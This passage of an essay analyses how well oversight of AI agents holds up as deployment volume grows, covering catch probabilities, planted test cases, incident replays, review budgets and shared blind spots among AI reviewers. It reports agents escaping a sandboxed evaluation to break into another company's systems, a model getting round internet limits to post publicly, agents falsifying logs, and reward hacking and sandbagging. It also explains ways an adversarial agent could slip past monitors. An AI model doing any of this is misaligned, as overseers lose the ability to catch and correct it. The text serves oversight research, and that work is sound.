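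The catch probability is the product of the shares, so it can't exceed the smallest one, and a high figure for any one share gives only an upper limit. Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of its traffic, its filters pass 5% of the bad actions in that traffic to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 70% of the bad actions they receive. The catch probability is then 3.5%. In the 53% example, perfect coverage would raise the catch probability only to 56%, whereas perfect filters would raise it to 66.5% and perfect reviewers to 76%.

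Coverage, c, is the share of bad actions that are monitored. A company can easily count its logs, but that count gives the share of all actions that are monitored. The two shares differ if agents behave worse where nobody monitors them. If bad actions are ten times as common in the unmonitored 5% of traffic as elsewhere, that traffic contains about a third of them, and the catch probability falls from 53% to 37%.

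Coverage can also be zero in one part of a company while nearly complete elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 describes agents that got past the controls isolating a cybersecurity evaluation from the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the evaluation would show the models' full abilities. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the company's monitor for agents' written reasoning was not running on this evaluation, so its accuracy made no difference. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

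The share s falls as volume grows. With the monitor that has a gap of 3, 91% of bad actions in monitored traffic reach the example team at 10,000 actions a day, but only 18% reach it at 10 million. If coverage is 95% and the hit rate is 70%, the catch probability falls from 61% to 12%, even if nobody changes the monitor or the reviewers. A test result therefore needs to include the test's date and the volume at that time.

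Multiplying also gives the wrong answer if the shares come from different sets of cases. Suppose half of all bad actions are blatant and half are subtle. The filters pass on every blatant one and 60% of the subtle ones, or 80% overall. Reviewers given an equal mix of the two recognise 90% of the blatant ones and 50% of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. The product of 80% and 70% is 56%, but the true figure is 60%, because the filters pass on more of the blatant cases, which reviewers recognise more often. If the filters instead passed on every subtle case and 60% of the blatant ones, the true figure would be 52%. The safest method is to follow the same cases through the whole chain.

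### Planted cases

A company can test the whole review chain by planting cases among the transcripts that the monitor reads. Planting them directly in the reviewers' queue, as in the experiments on rare targets, measures only d. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted cases, so that the company doesn't shut down a working system because of an alarm about one of them.

Reviewers with a 90% hit rate would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of recognising all 29 planted cases in a test. A perfect score on 29 cases therefore supports a hit rate above 90% with 95% confidence. Demonstrating a higher hit rate takes more cases, as does demonstrating the same rate when reviewers miss one.

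| Hit rate to demonstrate | Cases needed if reviewers miss none | Cases needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

As with ordinary audits, the company has to set the number of planted cases in advance. If it plants 29, sees one miss, and then adds 17 more to reach 46, reviewers with a hit rate of exactly 90% will pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

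The result also applies only to cases like those planted, so a company worried about five kinds of misbehaviour needs 29 cases of each, or 145 in total. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing them would take 36 of the example team's 120 daily hours, and the team could spare that time every few months. Writing 145 convincing cases may well take longer than reviewing them.

An adversary can exploit a kind of misbehaviour that the filters usually miss, even if their average rate is high. Suppose that the filters pass on 98% of four kinds of planted case and 8% of the fifth. The average is 80%, as in the first example, so the calculated catch probability is still 53%. But an adversary that knows about the gap and uses only the fifth kind would be caught with probability 0.95 × 0.08 × 0.70, or about 5%. Even the lowest rate among the planted kinds may be too optimistic if the adversary has found a kind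 that the test did not include.

Companies can save reviewers' time by testing the automated filters on more cases than the reviewers. Running 1,000 planted transcripts through the filters takes no review hours, and if 800 survive, the margin of error on s is about 2.5 percentage points. Reviewers then judge 100 of the survivors, which takes 25 hours. If they recognise 70, the margin on d is about 9 points. With 95% coverage, the catch probability is about 46% to 60%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human stage, so extra cases would help most there.

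Hall and Thompson (2026), for example, tested one stage of the review chain in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They had AI models judge human-labelled agent transcripts collected by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to score well on a task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

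With a false alarm rate of 5%, the example team's saturation volume is 9,600 actions a day. At 100,000 actions a day, reviewers who opened alarms in random order would reach fewer than one in ten of them, and the share of misbehaviour caught would fall from 80% to about 8%. Hall and Thompson consider these AI auditors very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough where a company has to catch nearly every case.

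The sandbagging transcripts in Hall and Thompson's study typically came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, with the instruction edited out of the model's reasoning afterwards. This matters to anyone who plants cases, because a model that misbehaves for its own reasons might leave different traces. Two of the models they tried as auditors, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to judge the logs at all. A company that counts transcripts as covered even when its monitor refused to judge them will overstate c.

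### Replaying past incidents

Testing with real incidents avoids the problem of staged behaviour. A company can run a new monitor over the old transcript, which tests only the monitor because the agent's behaviour is fixed. It can also rebuild the situation and let the agent act again with new safeguards in place, which tests whether those safeguards stop the agent in time.

In 2026, after pausing internal access to its model for long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity.

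The hit rate in replays should be calculated only from runs in which the model misbehaves again. OpenAI notes that this does not always happen, partly because of chance and partly because the rebuilt environment is imperfect. If a company replays 20 situations, the agent misbehaves in 12 and the monitor catches 10 of those, the hit rate is 10 out of 12. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

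OpenAI's "low severity" rating is also open to question. In one of the misses, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both did little damage, partly by luck. When testing the monitor, it seems better to grade a miss by what the action would have done if it had worked.

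OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the Hugging Face incident. In a passage that Henry quotes, it reports that the monitoring system it had by the time of its report would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would be an encouraging amount of time to respond. But one success in one trial shows only, with 95% confidence, that the hit rate is above 5%. Developers who build a monitor after an incident may also tune it to that incident, perhaps unintentionally. To reduce this problem, a company with a dozen incidents on file could build its monitor using eight and test it on the other four.

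### What OpenAI reports

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it used one of its strongest models to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and sent people about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. People therefore reviewed about seven sessions a day, or between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total, depending on the exact number of sessions.

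These figures don't show how many bad actions the system missed. If all 1,000 alerts were genuine, there were about 1,900 bad actions in total if the chain caught 53% of them, and 20,000 if it caught 5%. The figures also don't show how much work each alert took. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 alerts take 250 hours, a part-time job for one person. At a full day each, they would keep about ten people busy for the five months. Outsiders need to know the hours spent per alert to judge whether the same staff could handle ten times as many.

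The number of alerts is also hard to interpret over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring as one of three ways the company measures how well its models behave, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But if volume doubles and the company makes its filters stricter to spare the reviewers, the number of confirmed cases may fall even though the agents behave exactly as before. To use the count as evidence of better behaviour, a company has to divide it by the catch probability, and measure that probability again whenever the filters change.

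OpenAI also reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose that 30 of 100 bad actions are obvious and employees report only those. A monitor that flags those 30 and 7 of the 70 subtle ones would flag every reported case but miss 63% of the bad actions. Agreement between two detection methods is good evidence that they catch most misbehaviour only when they tend to miss different cases.

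Coverage figures depend on which traffic the company counts. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports that outside testers estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2% for its internal Codex coding agents. The lower range is compatible with the 99.9% from March, since coding is only part of what agents do. But the lower range is the relevant one for an adversary that can choose where to act. OpenAI said that the missing 0.1% of coding traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups. If bad actions were a hundred times as common there as in the rest of the coding traffic, about 9% of all bad actions in coding traffic would escape the monitor.

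By October 2026, OpenAI had a system with four automated layers followed by a human response. The layers, numbered 0 to 3, are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it.

Activation probes suit the start of a chain because they read the model's internal activity and need little compute. They can also run in real time, according to *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire found an internal signal of reward hacking by comparing a model's average activity on simple code examples. Its probes caught some cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning missed.

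But Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three leading open models on three benchmarks. If half of 10,000 runs a day involved some cheating, even a probe with no false alarms would raise 5,000 alarms for a team that can do 480 audits. Cheating may be much rarer in ordinary work than on these benchmarks. Still, true alarms about minor misbehaviour can take up reviewers' time just as false ones can, so later layers have to separate the serious cases from the rest. Each serious case they dismiss as minor lowers s.

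Adding layers saves reviewers' time, but each layer can miss bad actions. If four successive layers each pass on 90% of the bad actions they receive, 66% reach a person. A company can reduce the loss by also passing on a random sample of what a layer did not flag. If Layer 1 flags 70% of bad actions and also passes on a random 5% of everything it did not flag, the share of bad actions reaching Layer 2 rises only from 70% to 71.5%, so the sample does little to help catch a single serious act.

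Like the example team's random audits, Layer 2's 5% sample is mainly useful for finding common failures and estimating how much Layer 1 misses. If Layer 2 finds 12 bad actions in the sample, Layer 1 has probably missed about 240 in total, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 420. At 10 million actions a day, the sample is about 500,000 actions. Only machines can review that many, so the estimate depends on how well Layer 2 judges them, and it will leave out any trick that deceives both layers.

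The later layers can fail in less obvious ways. According to Hall and Thompson, METR relied on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 a transcript, so a company could afford to do this for only a tiny part of its traffic. METR warned that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An automated investigator that does this could close a case because the agent gave a plausible excuse. According to Henry, METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Reviewers therefore need logs that the agents can't edit.

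### What Anthropic reports, and what GovAI recommends

GovAI assessed what Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly reported about offline monitoring and concluded that outsiders could not work out how effective either company's system was overall. It knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject. The assessment came before Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 and OpenAI's description of its four layers.

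Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned AI might do, but not how many of those transcripts reached a person. Later filters can discard what the monitor flagged. If a monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks and two later filters each keep 80% of what they receive, reviewers see only 58%. Flag rates are still worth publishing because a low rate would expose a very weak monitor, but they give only an upper limit on s and no information about d.

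The same gap affects Anthropic's search of its old transcripts for signs of internet access, in which Claude reviewed only the 1.9% that an initial scan had flagged. Any case with none of the traces the scan looked for would be among the other 472 million transcripts. If people read 3,000 of those at random and found no cases, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at about 472,000 cases. If Claude read 3 million at random and found none, the limit would drop to about 470, provided it recognised every case it read.

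GovAI makes five recommendations. In the first three, it asks for the shares in the product, or close equivalents. The other two concern speed and realism. The right-hand column shows what the example company might publish at 100,000 actions a day.

| What GovAI recommends | A possible entry for the example company |
|---|---|
| Report the fraction of model outputs monitored, by type of deployment | 99% for coding agents, 80% for research agents |
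| Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review | 660 of 1,000 |
| Report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate | 70 of 100 |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Half within 6 hours, nine-tenths within 2 days |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to real ones | A description of how the company wrote them, with examples |

An outsider can use the first three entries to calculate the chance of catching a bad action, which is 46% for a coding agent and 37% for a research agent if the filters and reviewers do equally well on both. A company-wide average would not show this difference.

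An incident that OpenAI describes shows why detection time matters. A model worked for an hour to get around the restrictions on its internet access, then posted its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the same contest had already seen the method and used it. By March 2026, OpenAI was sending more severe alerts to people within 30 minutes. That figure covers only attacks that the monitor flags, and leaving out the ones it misses makes detection look faster than it is.

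Realism is the hardest of the five to check from outside. A company could publish a few planted transcripts, or let independent experts read them in private if publication would help an adversary. The experts could also try to tell the planted transcripts from real ones. If they can do so easily, the monitor and the reviewers may be detecting signs of staging instead of misbehaviour.

GovAI's list leaves out the deployment volume, the number of audits and the hours reviewers spend on them. A company should add all three, because they determine how quickly the other figures go out of date. If the example company grew from 100,000 to 1 million actions a day with the same 120 hours of review, the number of synthetic attacks that reach a person would fall from 660 to about 380.

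## What has to change when volume grows tenfold, a hundredfold or a thousandfold

If the number of bad actions stays fixed as volume grows, a company has to increase its random audits in proportion to volume to keep the same catch probability. If the misbehaviour rate stays fixed, it doesn't need more audits. If bad actions increase, but more slowly than volume, the number of audits needed is somewhere in between. The table shows how many reviewers the example company would need to keep the catch probability that 20 reviewers gave it at 10,000 actions a day.

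| Growth | Actions a day (N) | Bad actions stay fixed | Bad actions grow with the square root of N | Bad actions grow with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tenfold | 100,000 | 200 | 64 | 20 |
| Hundredfold | 1 million | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Thousandfold | 10 million | 20,000 | 633 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, 20 reviewers are only enough to keep the company aware of a problem that has grown a thousandfold. To keep total harm from rising, the company has to cut the rate of misbehaviour a thousandfold, and showing that it has done so takes a thousand times as many clean audits.

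### How volume and supervision time have moved

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents had first overtaken employees in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news article about the study. The ratio therefore rose about sixfold in five months, doubling about every two months. If that pace continued, tenfold growth would take a little over six months and thousandfold growth about 19 months. An hour of agent work is not an action in the sense used here, and five months is a short period to extrapolate from, but a company planning its review budget a year ahead should at least consider a hundredfold rise.

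Supervision has grown too, though by much less. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, but this doesn't show how many hours people spent. Much of the work also has little to do with catching misbehaviour. Wilmers and colleagues describe employees building tools to see what their agents are doing and watching over chains of agents. People are already the slow part of the process, since agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond.

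Reading everything the agents write would take non-technical employees about half their working week. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary on the study, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) gives the reading time by department, assuming that people read 250 words a minute. Reading a week of output from one employee's agents would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The example team has 600 review hours in a five-day week, so it could read the output of one engineer's agents and less than half of a second engineer's.

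The evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. A survey reported by the Miami Herald found that most employees spend over six hours a week looking after their work chatbots, mostly correcting output and gathering the files the chatbots need. Even if employees already spent all of those hours looking for misbehaviour, someone with a 40-hour week who gave up all other work could increase that time less than sevenfold.

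### What each response buys at 10 million actions a day

Suppose 0.1% of actions can do irreversible harm, such as deleting backups or copying a model's weights to an outside server. That is 10 actions a day at the lowest volume and 10,000 at the highest. For each of the main responses, the table shows the chance that a single grave bad action reaches a reviewer at the highest volume. It assumes a reviewer costs $150,000 a year and the company can correctly identify irreversible actions.

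| Response | Reviewers | Yearly cost | Chance that the bad action reaches a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits, no change | 20 | $3 million | 0.0048% |
| Random audits, hiring in proportion | 20,000 | $3 billion | 4.8% |
| Alarms in random order, false alarm rate of 0.1% | 20 | $3 million | 3.8% |
| Alarms in random order, false alarm rate of 0.01% | 20 | $3 million | 38% |
| Random audits of irreversible actions only | 20 | $3 million | 4.8% |
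| Top 480 scores among irreversible actions, gap of 3 | 20 | $3 million | 91% |
| Holding every irreversible action until someone reviews it | 417 | $63 million | 100% |

**Hiring** reviewers in proportion to volume is the worst option in the table. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees, so 20,000 reviewers would be more than five times its entire staff. Each would need access to sensitive transcripts, so the company would have to trust 20,000 more people. Good reviewers may also be hard to find. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers eventually runs out of senior ones.

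**Cutting false alarms** tenfold raises the saturation volume tenfold. The monitor described earlier, which flags 80% of bad actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, saturates the team at 480,000 actions a day. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the limit rises to 4.8 million, still less than half the highest volume of 10 million. To reach that volume, the company would need to cut the original false alarm rate about 21-fold.

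Raising the monitor's threshold can quickly cut false alarms by 90%, but if scores follow the bell curves used earlier, the share of bad actions that the monitor flags then falls from 80% to 58%. Keeping that share at 80% takes a better monitor, one that separates the average scores of bad and ordinary actions by 4.6 standard deviations instead of 3.9. A manager told that false alarms are down 90% should ask how the hit rate changed on the same planted cases.

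**Reviewing only irreversible actions** brings the pool back to 10,000 a day and the audited fraction back to 4.8%. This offsets a thousandfold growth in volume without hiring anyone, provided that the company sorts the actions correctly. If it mistakes 5% of irreversible actions for harmless ones, nobody reviews those, and an adversary that learns which they are will use them. If it mistakes 1% of the other actions for irreversible ones, it adds about 100,000 to the pool, and the audited fraction falls to 0.44%.

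Sorting actions by permission seems safer than asking a model to judge how dangerous each one looks, because the company can count every action that uses a certain credential, whatever the agent wrote about its purpose. But a permission list won't reveal harm caused by several ordinary-looking steps together.

The 91% in the table is also probably too high. It is based on the assumption that the monitor separates good from bad among irreversible actions as well as it does among all actions. But a legitimate transfer of model weights looks much more like a theft than a routine bug fix does. With a gap of 2 instead of 3, the figure falls to 63%.

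**Reviewing whole sessions** reduces the number of items but lengthens each audit. If the 10 million actions are commands in sessions of 100, there are 100,000 sessions a day. If each session takes an hour to audit, the team can review 120 a day, containing 12,000 commands, or 25 times as many as before. The team gains time because a reviewer has to work out what the agent was doing only once per session. The gain disappears if a session takes 25 hours, the time needed for 100 separate audits, and it shrinks if reviewers skim. If their chance of recognising a bad command dropped from 73% to 10%, they would catch only about 3.4 times as much as before, and a single bad command would still have only about one chance in 8,000 of being caught.

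**Holding irreversible actions until someone has reviewed them** is the only response here that can prevent the damage. It also takes far fewer reviewers than hiring in proportion to volume. A team of 417 can check every irreversible action, while 20,000 reviewers sampling from everything would see 4.8% of those actions.

If the company keeps its 20 reviewers, agents can take at most 480 irreversible actions a day, however many agents there are. They reach that limit at 480,000 total actions a day. At 1 million, they request 1,000 irreversible actions a day, so the queue grows by 520 daily. A long queue tempts managers to reclassify actions as reversible and reviewers to approve quickly. An agent that wanted a bad action approved could add to the pressure by filing hundreds of harmless requests around it.

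Reviewers may also miss the bad action when they read it. At the highest volume, only one of the 10,000 actions held for review is bad, and under the earlier assumptions about rare targets, reviewers would catch it only 43% of the time. The company would therefore need to plant test cases among the held actions to keep reviewers alert.

### AI reviewers and the blind spots they share

The number of AI reviewers can grow with the number of agents, so the share of actions reviewed need not fall. The cost depends on how thorough the reviews are. Reviewing 10 million actions a day would cost $100,000 a day at one cent per action, but $3 billion a day at roughly $300 per action, which is what METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident cost per transcript.

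Several AI reviewers can read the same action, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things. Let u be the share of bad actions that no copy can recognise, and v the chance that one copy misses any other bad action. If j copies review each action, at least one of them recognises a bad action with probability

(1 − u) × (1 − v^j)

If every copy misses the same 10% of bad actions (u), and each copy independently has a 30% chance of missing any of the others (v), then one copy recognises 63% of bad actions, two recognise 82%, three 88% and five 89.8%. Adding more copies can't raise the share above 90%, because they all miss the same 10%.

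Even the 90% doesn't apply to an adversary, because it is an average over all kinds of bad action. An agent that uses only the kind reviewers can't detect is never caught. An agent built on the same model as its reviewers might be well placed to find that kind, because actions that would fool it are likely to fool them too.

Random audits by humans can reveal such a blind spot, but slowly. Suppose 0.01% of actions are bad and the AI reviewers cannot detect a tenth of those. A team that audits 480 random actions a day would come across one of these hidden actions about every 208 days. At 10 million actions a day, about 20,800 of them would occur in that time.

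Extra copies can also raise more false alarms. If each of five copies flags 0.1% of harmless actions and no two flag the same ones, together they flag 0.5%, and the saturation volume falls from 480,000 to 96,000 actions a day. If they all flag the same harmless actions, the number of false alarms doesn't rise, but the copies probably also miss the same bad actions.

#### A model of independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) tries to quantify shared blind spots. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three things: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the agent it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account, even if a regulator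 appointed the auditor.

One estimate of how much a second AI agent would catch uses the "beta factor" from reliability engineering, which is the share of failures that have a common cause. It assumes that an agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a cause in common with an auditor from the same model family. The auditor then catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed. If an internal audit team reports 60% of what its auditor finds, as the estimate also assumes, only 5.9% of the missed faults are reported.

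| AI auditor | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and tools | 90% | 9.9% |
| Different version of the model, some shared tools | 70% | 29.0% |
| Different vendor's model and tools | 46% | 50.9% |
| Several vendors' models plus fixed-rule checks | 5% | 85.9% |

Nobody measured these rates on real audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs and say the outputs shouldn't be quoted as expected detection rates for any real system. When they vary the two assumptions behind the 5.9% figure, it ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The ordering in the table is much more believable than the numbers and is useful in practice. For example, in their model, an internal team that switches to different vendors' models and tamper-proof records does about six times as well in the worst case as an outside firm that runs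 the agent's own model.

They conclude that, whatever rates are chosen, an audit that relies on logs can't detect rewriting by an operator who can change those logs, however good the auditor is. AI reviewers checking 10 million actions a day will read little besides logs, so the company has to protect the logs before it pays for more reviewers.

The evidence that different models share blind spots is better, though still indirect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave about as much information as two independent judges. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, then j judges are worth

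j / (1 + (j − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges worth two implies a ρ of about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3. Those judges were scoring pieces of text, though, and audits of agents might turn out better or worse.

Correlation doesn't prove that there is a hard ceiling. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that the same figures fit two explanations. Some faults may be invisible to every reviewer, or faults may vary in difficulty, so that even the hardest has some chance of detection. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of cases. With two reviewers, about 49 of 1,000 cases escape both under either explanation, so testing reviewers in pairs can't show which is right. With nine reviewers, as many as 46 escape all of them under the first explanation and about 9 under the second. A company can therefore find out which explanation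 applies by running nine AI reviewers on 1,000 planted cases, which takes no human review hours beyond writing the cases.

#### AI reviewers in practice

Government evaluators already use AI to read transcripts they can't get through by hand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search CAISI's past evaluations for agents that had cheated. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a method that CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators have since published together. Evaluators prepare the logs, design a scanner for a particular behaviour, validate it, and repeat.

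In this method, people spend their time on validation, because someone has to establish which transcripts really contain the behaviour. That time grows with the number of behaviours and new models but hardly at all with the number of actions, which makes the method attractive at high volume. But evaluators know well what cheating on a test looks like, and sabotage by a model trying to avoid scanners is harder to detect.

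### Automate, redesign or limit

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. Some would automate most oversight. OpenAI's system, the clearest example, has four automated layers before a person responds, and OpenAI says the purpose is to let responders step in before an incident escalates. The case for automation is that nothing else grows with volume. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises what CAISI learned from three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, lists "scaling human-driven monitoring alongside rapid rollouts" among the barriers to monitoring AI systems after release. It also lists hiring and training qualified experts.

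The same list contains reasons for doubt, such as fragmented logs and too little research on detecting deceptive behaviour. It also includes the open question of how to combine automated monitoring with monitoring that people have validated. The full report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), notes that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. The workshops recorded opinions and didn't test any system, but they suggest that companies are automating oversight before anyone has agreed how to check that it works.

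A second camp wants to redesign work around the people who oversee it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that oversight wears down the overseer. Hochstein, drawing on research into how people work with automation, argues that agents have a poor understanding of what the person is doing and so can't judge when to interrupt. One engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who ask for a juice box to be opened as urgently as if they had cut a finger. An agent that could rank its own requests honestly would save reviewers a lot of time, but an adversarial agent would rank its most harmful request last.

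So far, companies seem to be redesigning work to increase output rather than oversight. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. The interviews cover only one developer's customers, who judged value by output. The companies also described reduced hiring, which is hard to combine with a larger review team.

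Better working conditions can't offset the example's thousandfold growth in volume. If reviewers recognise 73% of the bad actions they read, perfect conditions could raise the number they catch by at most 37%. Redesign can do far more by changing what reaches reviewers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxing (running agents in an isolated environment) and safeguards that block actions. Withholding permissions from agents also reduces the kinds of action that people need to review.

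The third position is to limit AI to what people can oversee. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later, the company published measurements to support this (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). One of them, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how well the company can oversee what agents do on its systems and intervene. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have.

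*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each developer would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems.

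The proposal limits how capable a model may be but not how often it runs, which is a bigger gap for a review team. A company could stay under the limit while running the model a thousand times as often. A limit on volume could, for instance, allow more actions only while the measured chance of catching misbehaviour stays above a target.

Suppose the example company sets the target at a 50% chance of catching a single grave act, using the monitor with a gap of 3 and reviewers with a hit rate of 73%. It could then run about 81,000 actions a day. Doubling the team would double that limit, while keeping the same team and improving the monitor's gap from 3 to 4 would raise it to about 2.2 million. Such a rule would give a company that wants to grow a strong reason to improve its monitor and, if outsiders check the tests, to measure the monitor honestly.

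But a company that limits itself alone loses business to competitors that don't, and NIST lists competitive pressure as a barrier. A limit on the number of actions is also easy to evade by bundling a hundred commands into one. A company can avoid both problems by using permissions to limit irreversible actions, which seems the most practical version of the idea.

Much of the disagreement is about how many cases every AI reviewer would miss. If nine varied reviewers all miss only a few of 1,000 realistic planted cases, most of the budget should go to automation. If they all miss the same 46, more automation won't catch those, and the company has to restrict what agents can do. Until someone runs that test well, relying on AI reviewers alone for irreversible acts seems reckless.

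### Choosing a response by harm and growth

Each entry below assumes that the example team spends all 480 daily audits on that row. The sabotage row also assumes 100 subtle bad actions a day, a weak monitor with a gap of 1, and independent scores.

| Type of harm | Tenfold (100,000 a day) | Hundredfold (1 million a day) | Thousandfold (10 million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes, 1% of actions | Keep random audits, which have a 99% chance of finding one each day | Same audits, and retrain the agents on the results | Same audits, but cut the mistake rate, because total harm is 1,000 times higher |
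| Slow sabotage | Read the top scores: 99.7% chance that at least one bad action reaches a reviewer | The chance is 66%. Improve the monitor and investigate fewer cases in more depth | The chance is 17%. Check important results independently as well |
| A single irreversible act | Hold all 100 irreversible actions, which takes 5 reviewers | Hold all 1,000 with 42 reviewers, or remove permissions until 480 remain | Hold all 10,000 with 417 reviewers, or remove permissions until 480 remain |
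| Rare acts that every AI reviewer misses | Add another vendor's model and fixed-rule checks | Same, and remove permissions | Don't rely on review. Block the act or isolate the agents |

The measures in the table all draw on the same 120 reviewer hours. At tenfold growth, holding the 100 irreversible actions for review takes 25 hours and leaves time for 380 audits of other actions. At hundredfold growth, it would take 250 hours, more than twice what the team has. If the company wants to hold every irreversible action and still make 120 random audits a day, its 20 reviewers can support a volume of up to 360,000 actions a day, with no time left to read the monitor's top scores. Beyond that volume, it has to hire, remove permissions or stop adding agents. If volume doubles every two months, it will grow from 100,000 to 360,000 actions a day in less than four months, which leaves little time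 to recruit and train a reviewer.
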